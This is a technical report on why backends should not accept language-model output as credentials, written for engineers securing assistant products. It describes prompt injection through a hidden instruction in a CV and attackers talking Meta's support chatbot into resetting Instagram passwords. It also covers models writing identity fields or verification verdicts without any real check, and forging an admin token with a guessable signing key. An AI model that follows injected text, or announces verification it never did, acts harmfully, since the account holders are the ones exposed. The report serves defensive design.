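# Credentials written by a language model: why a backend should not accept them, and how to design assistants that do not need them

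## What a credential proves, and where the language model sits in an assistant

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of who someone is or what they may do, such as a password, a session cookie or a signed statement from a login service. A model-written credential is language model output that a backend (the databases and services behind a product) accepts as such proof. These credentials become a problem in assistant products, where a company connects a language model to customer accounts, payments or internal records and lets the model's output trigger actions in those systems.

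Suppose customer 1042 logs in to an online shop and asks its chat assistant to refund order 7781, which belongs to customer 1043. The model writes a refund request and puts 1043 in the customer number field, perhaps because customer 1042 typed that number into the chat. The payment service finds that this number matches the order's owner and approves the refund, although customer 1043 never asked for it. The shop's login page had established that the user was customer 1042, but that fact never reached the payment service, which identified the customer by the number the model wrote.

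### Authentication, authorization, issuers and verifiers

Authentication means establishing who is making a request. Authorization means deciding whether that party may perform this action on this object. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the example of an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. Even if the computer identifies both employees with certainty, it must refuse to give the reservation agent the list. Similarly, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), points out that an agent may present a valid security token and still lack the authority for a particular request. In the shop, authentication establishes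 that the request comes from customer 1042, and authorization decides whether customer 1042 may refund order 7781.

The issuer is the service that creates a credential after checking its holder, and the verifier is the service that checks a credential when someone presents it. One company often runs both.

The word "token" has two unrelated meanings here. A security token is a credential in the form of a string, such as a session cookie or an access token. A text token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. Writing one text token at a time, a model can produce a string that looks exactly like a security token.

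Looks count for little, because a credential gets its force from the way it came into being. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed rules on this, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*. One chapter, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, lists the secrets on which logins and sessions rest. The main ones are these:

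| Secret | Who creates it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The user, or the service at random | Logging in |
| Look-up secret, such as a code from a printed list | The service | Proving, once per code, that the user has the list |
| Out-of-band secret, such as a code sent to a phone | The verifier | Proving that the user has the device |
| One-time passcode | The user's own device or app | Proving that the user has that device or app |
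| Session secret | The verifier, at authentication | Continuing a session after login |

An assistant product handles session secrets more often than any other credential, because the browser sends one, usually as a cookie, with each request after login. The verifier checks a password or a device, then creates the secret and records whose session it opens. The credentials in the table are all created by the user, the user's device or the service that does the checking, not by a language model writing replies in a chat.

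### What an issued credential carries

Five things separate an issued credential from a string that merely has the right shape. NIST's *Session Management* chapter covers four of them.

- **A prior check.** The service must generate the session secret in direct response to an authentication event.
- **A binding to a person.** The secret ties the user's software to the service, so the service can tell whose session a request belongs to.
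- **An intended recipient.** A security token can name the services it is meant for, and any other service should turn it away.
- **An expiry.** After a set time the service must stop accepting the secret.
- **A way to revoke it.** When the user logs out, the user's software must erase or invalidate the secret.

NIST also requires the secret to come from an approved random generator and to be inaccessible to intermediaries between the service and the user's device.

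Even a genuine access token, which lets an application use services on a user's behalf, does not prove that the user is present. The token may remain valid long after the user has closed the application, so NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is there.

### How a signature exposes a changed claim

A verifier can look a session cookie up in its own records. Some security tokens instead carry the facts inside them, along with a signature that protects those facts from alteration. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, specify a common format with three parts: a header that names the signing method, a set of claims, and the signature. A token for customer 1042 might contain:

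```
header      {"typ":"JWT", "alg":"HS256"}
claims      {"iss":"login.shop.example", "sub":"1042",
             "aud":"orders", "exp":1796482800}
signature   HMAC-SHA-256(key, header + "." + claims)
```

The claims give the issuer (`iss`), the subject (`sub`), the intended recipient, or audience (`aud`), and the expiry time (`exp`). The expiry time is written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 3 p.m. UTC on December 5, 2026. The signature is a 256-bit number that depends on every character of the encoded header and claims, and on a secret key that the issuer and the verifier share.

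The encoding doesn't hide the claims, so anyone who holds the token can decode them, change 1042 to 1043 and encode them again. But when the verifier computes the signature over the altered text, it won't match the one attached to the token, and the verifier will reject the token. The forger would need the key to produce a matching signature.

This protection has limits, which are described in the standard. The format permits an unsecured variant, with "none" as the method in its header and an empty signature. An application must decide which methods to accept, and one that accepts "none" has no protection. The four claims in the example are also optional, so an application must state which ones it requires. A signature does not stop a thief from presenting an unaltered copy of a token, although another claim, a unique identifier called `jti`, can help a verifier spot reuse. Jones and colleagues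 advise against basing any trust decision on a token's contents unless cryptography secures them and ties them to the context of that decision.

A tool call that contains `customer_id=1043` fails that rule. It makes the same statement as a `sub` claim and has no signature behind it.

### The path of a request

Between the customer and the payment service stand two more components, the model and the host. The host is the ordinary program around the model that builds its input, reads its output and runs its tool calls. The refund request travels like this:

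1. The browser sends the customer's message to the host, along with the session cookie that the login service issued to customer 1042.
2. The host looks up the cookie. It now has a checked identity, customer 1042.
3. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model is to work from: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far. The cookie need not be in it. If the host adds a line giving the customer's number as 1042, the model has that number as text, with no means of checking it.
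4. The model writes a tool call, structured output that names a function and its arguments: `refund_order(order_id=7781, customer_id=1043)`.
5. The host runs the function, which contacts the backend. In the shop it does so under the assistant's own account, which covers every customer's orders.
6. The backend authenticates the assistant, correctly. About the person at the browser it has only what the arguments contain.
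7. The result goes back into the context, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

The host holds good evidence of who the customer is, but the backend, which moves the money, depends on what the host forwards. If the host forwards only the model's arguments, the backend never receives that evidence. To demonstrate this gap, the security firm Quarkslab built a medical assistant whose record-fetching tool took the patient's number from the model, although the session on the same server already held the logged-in user's number.

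Larger products have more layers between the user and the tools. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers of authority: the human user, the company that deploys the assistant, a main agent, the sub-agents it starts, and the tools. Sub-agents may have separate memories and credentials, which creates more points where the original user's identity can be lost. Surapani and colleagues argue that for each call, the system has to establish whose authority the call exercises and for what task, as well as which credential it uses.

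### One stream of text, and prompt injection

The number 1043 can get into the tool call because a language model does not receive instructions and data separately. Everything in its context, including the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of a fetched web page, reaches it as a single sequence of text tokens, and its one operation is to predict what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A programmer can send a database its instructions and its data separately, and the engine will then never run the data as an instruction.

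Prompt injection exploits this by using text from an untrusted source to steer the model as if it were an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The applicant does this without accessing the recruiter's system. Developers can make such attacks harder by training models to prioritize genuine instructions or by marking which passages are data. But David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can eliminate SQL injection, its database counterpart.

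The shop has this problem even without an attack. Customer 1042 may have mistyped an order number, or may be asking on behalf of a relative, and the model may fill in 1043 because that number appears next to the order. Even with a perfect defence against prompt injection, the payment service would still receive an identity that nobody had checked.

### Four kinds of model-written credential

Model output can end up serving as a credential in four ways, and each leaves a different gap.

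- **A secret the model makes up.** A customer asks for a temporary password, the model writes one, and the backend sets it on the account. No issuer checked anyone, and no random generator produced the string.
- **A real secret the model passes on.** The host places a genuine access token in the context, and the model copies it into a tool call. An issuer did stand behind this token, but any text in the context can now influence where the token goes and what it pays for.
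- **An identity the model fills in.** This is the `customer_id=1043` of the refund request. The value may well be a real customer's number, and nothing connects it to the person who is asking.
- **A verdict the model announces.** The model writes that the customer has passed verification or has agreed to a charge, and the backend skips its own check. Attackers got Meta's AI chatbot to reset Instagram passwords after email verification failed, in a breach that Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, and Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, both reported.

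### The confused deputy

The refund is an example of the confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that gets led into using it for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, introduced the name to describe an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

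Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

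Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. Having the compiler refuse the name of the billing file would not protect the other sensitive files in the directory, and having it refuse the whole directory could block users with legitimate access to files there. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, with no way to state which it was using for a given file. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. If users could supply only capabilities they already held, the user could not have pointed the compiler at the billing file.

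An order number works like the file name in this story. It identifies order 7781 and carries no authority, so the authority comes from the assistant's own account. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition precisely. Let *R* be the set of all pairs of a party and a resource which that party may access. The agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

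(user, resource) ∉ *R*, while (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

Both conditions are met in the shop, because customer 1042 (the user) is not allowed to access order 7781 (the resource) but the shop's assistant (the agent) is. The framework's own example is an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salaries, when the assistant is allowed to open the personnel database but the employee is not.

A language model is a worse deputy than the compiler in one respect, because it can't be relied on to state whose authority it is using. Tymshare's engineers could rewrite the compiler to do so every time. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model writes. David C also suggests that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the product may be a poor use for a language model.

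### Complete mediation

The principle behind such safeguards is older still. Saltzer and Schroeder picture each protected object behind a wall with one door and a guard at the door. The guard needs to know who may enter, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove who they are. Complete mediation requires the guard to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system must have a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which applies directly to assistants. They also advise suspicion of any design that saves time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed. They offer their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to re-examine the design.

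Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents by checking each tool call when it is made, rather than granting broad trust once when the agent starts. This report uses "per-call authorization" to mean a check of each tool call, with its actual argument values, before it takes effect. For the refund, the host takes the customer number 1042 from the session and the order number 7781 from the tool call, looks up the order's owner, finds customer 1043, and refuses. The host does not use the `customer_id` that the model wrote, so the function does not need that argument.

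## How assistant products come to accept the model's word

The online shop's payment service can come to rely on a language model's statements about customers without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen through five ordinary design steps, each of which saves work or solves a real problem. Some of the steps were safe until a model replaced the code or person that used to supply the facts.

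### An internal interface becomes a tool

Before the shop had an assistant, only its own website called the refund function. The website took the customer number from the session, so the payment service could trust it without checking it again. When the shop wants an assistant that gives refunds, a developer registers the function as a tool because it already works. The payment service's code stays the same, but the customer number now comes from the model. The same thing can happen to a function that sets a temporary password. The website's code used to generate the password at random, but now the model writes it.

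Some toolkits can turn a product's whole web interface into tools for a model. One is FastMCP, which builds servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Its tutorial calls writing a wrapper by hand for every function "tedious, error-prone, and hard to maintain", and offers to convert the entire interface automatically. Other FastMCP documentation recommends automatic conversion for prototypes but advises against using it to mirror a whole interface, because it says models perform better with a curated set of tools. There is also a security reason, since each converted function still relies on its developers' assumptions about who calls it. A 2026 advisory in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in the conversion feature itself that let attackers use the server's own credentials to reach private functions outside the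 published description of the interface.

ServiceNow, whose software runs help desks for large organizations, extended an older chatbot interface to AI agents. According to the security firm AppOmni, the interface originally let chatbots on services such as Slack pass employees' messages to ServiceNow's own chatbot, which could only follow workflows set by developers. Each outside bot authenticated itself with a fixed secret, and a linking feature matched the sender to a ServiceNow account. ServiceNow reused this arrangement for AI agents, with the same secret for every customer, and matched users by email address alone. Anyone with the secret could then act as any user whose email address they knew.

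ServiceNow acknowledged in an advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), that an unauthenticated user could impersonate someone else. It had updated most of its hosted systems on October 30, 2025. AppOmni considers the impersonation a fairly small risk by itself, but with AI agents behind the interface, its researcher could create a new administrator account. The email address used for the impersonation came from the requester, not a model, but ServiceNow's software accepted it because a supposedly trusted program had passed it along. AppOmni supposes that ServiceNow wanted a seamless experience for users.

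### Function signatures become blanks to fill

A model needs a description of each tool, with its name, purpose and arguments. Frameworks usually generate this from the function's signature, the line of code that lists its inputs. In simplified form, the shop's refund function gives:

```
def refund_order(order_id: int, customer_id: int)

{"name": "refund_order",
 "parameters": {"order_id":    {"type": "integer"},
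                "customer_id": {"type": "integer"}},
 "required":   ["order_id", "customer_id"]}
```

This is sensible engineering, because developers don't have to write the description twice and it stays consistent with the code. But the signature doesn't distinguish the argument for what the user wants from the one that identifies the user. Both are required integers, so the model supplies both. Microsoft (2024) pointed out this risk to developers.

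The widely used framework LangChain has a way to prevent this. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* uses the example of a function that takes a list of pets and a user's ID, and stores the pets as that user's favourites. If the developer marks the ID as a value to inject, LangChain leaves it out of the description that the model receives, and the host adds it when the function runs. LangChain warns that letting the model control the user ID may be a security risk. The marker is still in the current reference, LangChain's *InjectedToolArg*, and newer LangChain documentation describes a runtime parameter through which tools can read user data. Both methods depend on the developer recognizing which arguments are security fields, because LangChain includes any unmarked argument in the description it gives the model.

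Other fields have the same problem. If a signature includes `access_token`, the model can fill it only by copying a real token from its context or by making one up. If it includes `identity_verified`, the model can simply write `true`. Type checks don't help much. A framework will reject "abc" as a customer number but accept 1043, because it is a valid integer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three agent toolkits and found that none of them checks by default whether a call's values are authorized.

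### One account serves every customer

The assistant has to log in to the payment service, and a program that calls another program usually does so with its own account. With this setup, the shop has one secret to store, customers see no extra login screens, and the assistant can finish a task after the customer has left.

With a shared account, the payment service can identify the requesting customer only from the arguments, as in the refund request. This is one reason a function has a `customer_id` argument, which the generated description then exposes to the model.

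Sometimes the shared account belongs to a person. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming, the person who builds an agent can connect its tools using their own login. Everyone who uses the agent then inherits that person's permissions. Microsoft (2026) reports that builders often do this for convenience during development or testing, and the published agent keeps using their login. Copilot Studio's tools use the end user's credentials by default, and the product warns builders who change this.

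Builders also lend their credentials to agents because some agents run when no user is there to sign in. Microsoft warns in its instructions for administrators that agents which run on a schedule or in the background will fail if builders are not allowed to do this. An administrator who forbids it has to give up those agents or find another way to authorize them.

In one of Microsoft's examples, a support worker builds a help desk agent and connects it to an internal database of customer information. The worker then turns off authentication for the agent, reasoning that only colleagues will use it. As a result, neither the database nor the agent identifies the person asking. Microsoft says such agents are surprisingly common, and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one.

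Advisory GHSL-2026-002 (GitHub Security Lab, 2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI, an AI platform that organizations run on their own machines. A request to the chat interface could name the tools to use, and the software looked them up by identifier without checking whether the user had permission for them. It then ran them with a shared authentication token stored on the server. A user who supplied the right identifier could therefore run a restricted tool with the server's privileges.

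The server should not have trusted the list, because it had no way to know that the request came from the platform's own web page, which could offer each user only the permitted tools. An AI agent built by the lab found the flaw in version 0.6.43, and two of the lab's researchers reviewed it. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45350 Detail* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authorization and lists 0.8.6 as the fixed version. The user supplied the list in this case, but a backend that doesn't check whether the user is allowed to use a tool would also accept a tool identifier from a model.

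### MCP servers that keep an approval

Many assistants reach their tools through an MCP server, a separate program that holds the credentials for outside services and runs the tool calls. A user might authorize the server once, for example by signing in to Slack. The server can tie that approval to the user or apply it to every later call. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) explains why developers do the latter. A server can't rely on a language model to carry the user's identity from one call to the next, so the developer has the server ask the user directly and store the result. The agent can then continue without interruptions, but the stored approval is tied to the server and applies to anyone who calls it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to distrust this kind of remembered permission.

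Huang and colleagues took 6,137 servers from two existing datasets. Of these servers, 2,421 were written in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. More than two-thirds came from three online marketplaces. About 85% had no more than 50 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, so the sample contains many small projects.

The researchers built an analysis tool called MCPAuthChecker, which worked in three stages:

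1. It found the places in each server's code where an incoming tool call starts to run something.
2. It traced the paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service, and looked for an authorization check along each path.
3. Where a path contained authorization code but its effect was unclear, it started the server, made calls, and recorded whether they succeeded.

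On a random sample of 100 projects, the authorization detector had a recall of 92.3% for Python and 90.1% for the other two languages, so it can be wrong about an individual server.

The study classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure, but not all of them reused approvals. Its categories add up to 1,279 servers with no authorization check at all, 242 that checked once and stored the result, and 1,639 that checked while running but relied on state in memory or applied the checks unevenly. Some servers fall into more than one group. Even if every server in the last two groups reused approvals, they would make up less than a third of the sample, so the counts don't support the abstract's claim that most servers rely on persistent authorization. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Among rated servers, 35% of those with more than 1,000 stars were secure, compared with 48% of those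 with 50 or fewer.

If a server doesn't tell its callers apart, then once one person has authorized it, anyone else who can reach it over the network can make tool calls under that person's approval, without stealing a password or token. Huang and colleagues found a Slack server and an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cost server that logged in once with powerful credentials and used them for every call. A later caller could read and post Slack messages, or look up an organization's cloud usage, and the requests would reach Slack and AWS under a valid login.

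The most alarming examples in the paper, running commands on the host machine and controlling its browser, come from servers that never authenticated anyone, so they don't show the danger of a server reusing an earlier approval. That danger also depends on who can reach the server, and one that accepts calls only from a single person's computer has few later callers. Huang and colleagues analysed code and ran local tests, so the 46.4% measures weak designs, not break-ins.

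They blame the server developers for the problem, not the protocol. Their proposed fix creates a separate session for each connection, ties it to the caller, and checks each tool call against it. In their sample code, the server compares a name supplied by the caller with a stored one, which helps only if something else has already authenticated that name. More recently, the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in MCP software, including a way around some authentication checks in an AWS server, which AWS confirmed in October 2026. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), one of the firm's founders also attributes the flaws mainly to how developers had implemented the protocol.

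### A support worker's judgement disappears

When the shop handled refunds by telephone, the refund screen might have had a box labelled "identity confirmed". A support worker ticked it after asking some questions or calling the customer back on the number in the file. The software accepted the tick from anyone logged in as staff. That was reasonable because the shop had trained its staff, and a worker who found a request odd could stop and ask a colleague. The shop never wrote that judgement into the software, so its role is easily overlooked when an assistant takes over the screen.

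The assistant gets the worker's script and checkbox, which is now an argument, `identity_confirmed=true`. Its transcripts may look much like those of the old calls. But the model can write `true` after a proper check, after a customer says a colleague has already done one, or for no good reason, and the backend receives the same value each time.

Companies have a strong commercial reason to make this change, especially in account recovery, where locked-out customers want help at once. Meta promised that its support assistant would make recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. But a trick that works on an assistant may work for everyone who copies it. Human workers fall for false stories too, though a story that fools one worker may fail with the next. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for tricking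 Meta's assistant circulated on Telegram before the Instagram takeovers.

### A rule in the system prompt passes for an access control

The shop's developers may notice the gap and add a rule that the assistant should refund only orders belonging to the customer in the chat. They put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. When they test it, the assistant declines to refund a stranger's order, and the problem seems solved. The rule is quick to write and easy to read, and it requires no changes to the payment service. Such instructions do have a use. Microsoft lists agents without instructions among its ten common misconfigurations, because such agents drift from their purpose and are easier to manipulate.

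The payment service, however, pays when it receives a refund request. It doesn't receive the rule or any evidence that the model followed it, so the developers are treating the request itself as proof that the order belongs to the customer.

A refund example in *The Tool-Call Authorization Layer Nobody Wrote*, a blog post on tianpan.co, shows how easily a rule in the prompt can fail. A customer asks for a refund on a second order and says the order is theirs. The developer's rule and the customer's claim are both text in the context, so the outcome depends on how the model weighs them. The post calls such a rule "a polite request to a non-deterministic process", applied by the component an attacker is trying to manipulate. Cautious tool names have the same weakness, as do descriptions that tell the model to call a tool only after the user confirms.

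Testing can't turn the rule into an access control either. An access control gives the same answer for a given customer and order however the customer phrases the request. Twenty successful test chats are evidence about those twenty phrasings and similar ones. In guidance for websites that offer tools to AI agents, Chrome for Developers (2026) considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside a language model.

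### An identifier as proof in AI-written code

When a developer asks a model to write the backend, the same kind of mistake can end up in ordinary code. In 2026 the security firm Sygnia described its test of a customer sign-up system that a financial institution had built largely with Anthropic's model Claude. Applicants often leave a form half finished and come back before they have an account or a password, so the system gave returning applicants a temporary access token. To get one, a person only had to present the applicant's GUID, a long identifier for a database record.

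Anyone with another applicant's GUID could see that person's Social Security number, payment information and identity checks, along with the records of co-applicants. According to The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath*, the plan included expiring tokens, limits on repeated requests, audit logs and detection of suspicious activity. None of these controls verified that the person requesting a token was the applicant.

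Claude wrote the program here, not the credential, so this case is related to the shop's problem but isn't an instance of it. Both systems accepted an identifier as proof of identity. Sygnia, the vendor that reported the case, did not name its client and launched a paid AI security service on the same day. The Next Web points out that nobody can independently verify the findings. The mistake is plausible, because the security firm Wiz found a similar one in Base44, a platform that builds applications with AI. An application's ID, which was not secret, was enough to create a verified account on a private application.

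Sygnia advises developers who ask a model for such code to include the missing requirement in the prompt, namely that identifiers are not secrets and that issuing a token requires independent proof. It also advises them to request tests in which one applicant tries to get access as another.

### Which step leads to which credential

The pairings below are tendencies, and a product that has taken several of these steps can accept several kinds of model-written credential.

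| Design step | What the backend accepts | Kind of credential |
|---|---|---|
| An internal interface becomes a tool | Values that trusted code used to supply, such as a customer number or a new password | An identity the model fills in, or a secret it makes up |
| A function signature becomes the tool description | Whatever the model writes in the security fields | An identity the model fills in, or a real secret it passes on |
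| One account serves every customer | A customer number in the arguments, because the login identifies only the assistant | An identity the model fills in |
| An assistant replaces a support worker | A value or sentence confirming that the customer passed a check | A verdict the model announces |
| A system prompt rule replaces a check | The tool call itself, as a sign that the model followed the rule | A verdict the model announces by making the call |

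## Passwords and tokens the model makes up

When the shop's assistant makes up a temporary password for a customer who can't log in, nobody has checked who that customer is. Even an unguessable password wouldn't prove their identity, and this one may be easy to guess because of the way language models produce text.

### Likely text and random text

A secure password generator draws each character independently and gives every character the same chance, which is 1 in 70 for an alphabet of 70 characters. A language model instead computes a probability for every text token in its vocabulary, based on everything written so far, and the software running the model draws the next token from those probabilities. The draw is still random, but the probabilities are very uneven because training adjusts the model to predict what usually comes next.

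Asking the model to be random doesn't fix this. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models from the Qwen and Gemini families to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, with one pick per call. All four models in their statistical test failed by a very wide margin. The models' written reasoning described the required distribution correctly, but their answers clustered on certain digits, such as 7.

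In another of their tests, a model had to choose which of four servers to inspect while an attacker watched for patterns. Choosing each server with equal probability would have limited the attacker to a 75% success rate. Against three Gemini models, an attacker who targeted the least-inspected server would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time.

Some of the bias comes from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four assistant versions. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the assistant versions wrote 7 far too often, and their answers were at least roughly ten times further from uniform than the base model's. They also avoided repetition. A random sequence of ten such integers most often contains three repeats, but the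 assistant versions most often produced none. Larger models were not reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter versions were further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter ones on single integers, but the larger assistant versions spread their numbers much more evenly in sequences of ten.

### Fifty requests for a password

In February 2026, the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 to generate a password in each of 50 fresh conversations for *Vibe Password Generation*. Only 30 of the passwords were distinct. One, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times, and three others came up twice each.

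Common strength meters, including the one in the password manager KeePass, rated a password from the same model at about 100 bits, which would make it excellent. A meter scores one password at a time and relies on an assumption about how its characters were chosen, but the pattern shows up only across several passwords. Of the 50, 26 began with a capital G, and all 26 continued with the same seven characters. No password repeated a character, although a random 16-character password from a 70-character alphabet avoids repeats only about 16% of the time. West and Potts measured the same avoidance of repetition with integers.

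GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also produced patterned passwords in Irregular's tests. *The Bot Fingerprint*, by the secrets-detection company GitGuardian, then extended the work to 40 models from 11 providers, with 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique. The GPT-5 family never repeated a whole password but reused fragments. A Llama model used the same six-character fragment in 96% of its passwords.

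The patterns in a model's passwords depend on the setup. GitGuardian's Opus passwords always began with a lowercase letter, whereas most of Irregular's began with a capital G. An attacker would therefore want samples from the same product, and anyone can get these from a public assistant that hands out temporary passwords.

GitGuardian also built statistical models of the passwords each AI model tends to produce, and used them to check 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed about 28,000 (0.08%) as written by a language model and concluded that the problem was not widespread. The sample covers passwords exposed in code, so it doesn't measure how many support assistants give model-written passwords to customers.

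### Counting the bits

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a string is, given the process that produced it. The usual version is Shannon entropy. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ*, then

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

For one character drawn evenly from 70, every *pᵢ* is 1/70 and *H* is log₂ 70, or 6.13 bits. The first characters of Claude's 50 passwords give much less:

| First character | Count | *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* |
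|---|---|---|---|
| G | 26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| k | 9 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| g | 7 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| x, T, K and j | 2 each | 0.04 each | 0.74 together |
| Total | 50 | 1.00 | 2.08 |

Irregular repeated this for each position and added the results, estimating about 27 bits for the whole password. A random one would have 16 × 6.13, or about 98 bits. These figures correspond to about 134 million (2²⁷) and 3 × 10²⁹ (2⁹⁸) equally likely passwords. The 27-bit estimate is probably too high, because adding the positions separately ignores the links between them. For instance, every password in this sample that begins with G has the same next seven characters.

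Irregular made its second estimate from GPT-5.2's probabilities, since OpenAI's interface can report the five most likely text tokens at each step. In these passwords, each text token was basically a single character. The first character had a 46% chance of being a lowercase v, and its entropy was about 2.19 bits. The fifteenth had a 99.7% chance of being a 2. The entropy of all 20 characters totaled about 20 bits, or roughly a million possibilities, whereas a random password of that length would have more than 120 bits. This estimate is based on a single password, and it is somewhat low because Irregular counted all the unlisted characters as one outcome.

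Developers can make a model's output more varied by raising a setting called temperature. If the model gives token *i* a score *zᵢ*, the software draws it with a probability proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A higher *T* makes the probabilities more even. Irregular's main tests used 0.7. At 1.0, the highest value available for Claude, the most common password still came up twice in ten requests, and at 0 it came up all ten times. Gu and colleagues used temperatures as high as 10 in their sampling tests and still found biased samples, and the models often failed to answer in the required format.

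### Why an average misleads

Shannon entropy is an average over all outcomes, but an attacker doesn't guess average passwords. The attacker starts with the likeliest one. Min-entropy measures the protection against that first guess:

*H*min = −log₂(max *pᵢ*).

In Irregular's sample, the most common password came up in 18 of 50 requests, a probability of 0.36, so the min-entropy is −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits. An attacker who guesses that password first succeeds 36% of the time. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for that probability runs from about 24% to 50%, but even at the lower end the min-entropy is only about 2 bits.

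A six-digit code chosen uniformly at random has a Shannon entropy and a min-entropy of about 20 bits each, and a first guess succeeds one time in a million. Six random digits therefore protect an account against a first guess far better than Claude's sixteen characters.

NIST's rules for secrets depend on this kind of randomness. A password that the service assigns must be random. Codes that a service sends to a phone can be as short as six digits, but they must come from an approved random bit generator with a security strength of at least 112 bits. If a code is shorter than 64 bits, the service must also limit failed attempts, normally to no more than 100 in a row on one account. An attacker who makes 100 different guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

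The same limit of 100 guesses would not reliably protect Claude's passwords, because they were not equally likely. If a password with 27 bits of entropy were one of 134 million equally likely passwords, 100 guesses would succeed less than once in a million. An attacker who tried only the four passwords that Claude produced more than once would have matched 24 of the 50.

NIST also requires services to check each new password against a list of common or compromised ones. Such a list could include the password Claude generates most often, but the check compares whole passwords, so a variant with two characters changed would pass.

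### Signing keys that repeat across applications

Someone who guesses the key that a service uses to sign its security tokens can open every account, not just the one a guessed password would open, because they can write a token for any user and sign it correctly.

Language models choose guessable keys when they write an application's configuration. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security company Invicti had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models build 20,656 web applications, asking for each to be production-ready. Many had signing keys, API keys and database passwords written directly into their files, and each model kept reusing its own set. The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of the applications, nearly 6%. Invicti says the models learned this from code full of such examples.

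The researcher showed the consequence on a restaurant ordering application that GPT-5 had written with the signing key it used most often. The researcher logged in as an ordinary customer, changed the role in the token from customer to administrator, and signed the token again with that key. The application accepted it and opened the administrator's dashboard. The signature check worked correctly, but a valid signature shows only that someone with the key produced it. In the shop, the same weakness would let customer 1042 put 1043 in the `sub` claim and pass the check.

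These applications existed only for the study, and a developer might replace the keys before launch, so Invicti's counts don't measure how many such keys are in applications that companies run. The researcher reviewed only a few dozen applications fully by hand, and found fewer classic flaws, such as SQL injection, than expected.

Irregular found a less obvious version of this mistake in a server written by a coding agent. The server read its API key from a setting, but used a key written by the model if the setting was missing. It would start normally either way, and the operator would get no warning that the key was in the source code. A safer program does not start without a key, and the deployment process creates a new random key for each installation.

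### Checks that look only at the format

A backend may accept a made-up code even if it matches no code that was ever issued. Suppose the shop's reset codes have eight characters, each a letter or a digit, and the backend checks only that a code has this form. The check may once have been adequate, if the function's only caller always passed on codes that the login service had issued. But a model can write a string of the same form because it has seen one in its context, or just because a customer asked for a code.

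An eight-character code drawn from 36 letters and digits has 36⁸ possible values, about 2.8 trillion. A shop that checks only the format accepts all of them. If the shop instead looks up each submission in its records and has 1,000 unused codes outstanding, a random guess succeeds about once in 2.8 billion attempts.

A better random generator wouldn't help, since the backend never compares the string with anything. NIST's rules for codes sent to a phone require the service to accept each code only once, and only within ten minutes. To do that, the service needs a record, made when it issued the code, that includes whose account the code was for. No such record exists for a string the model made up.

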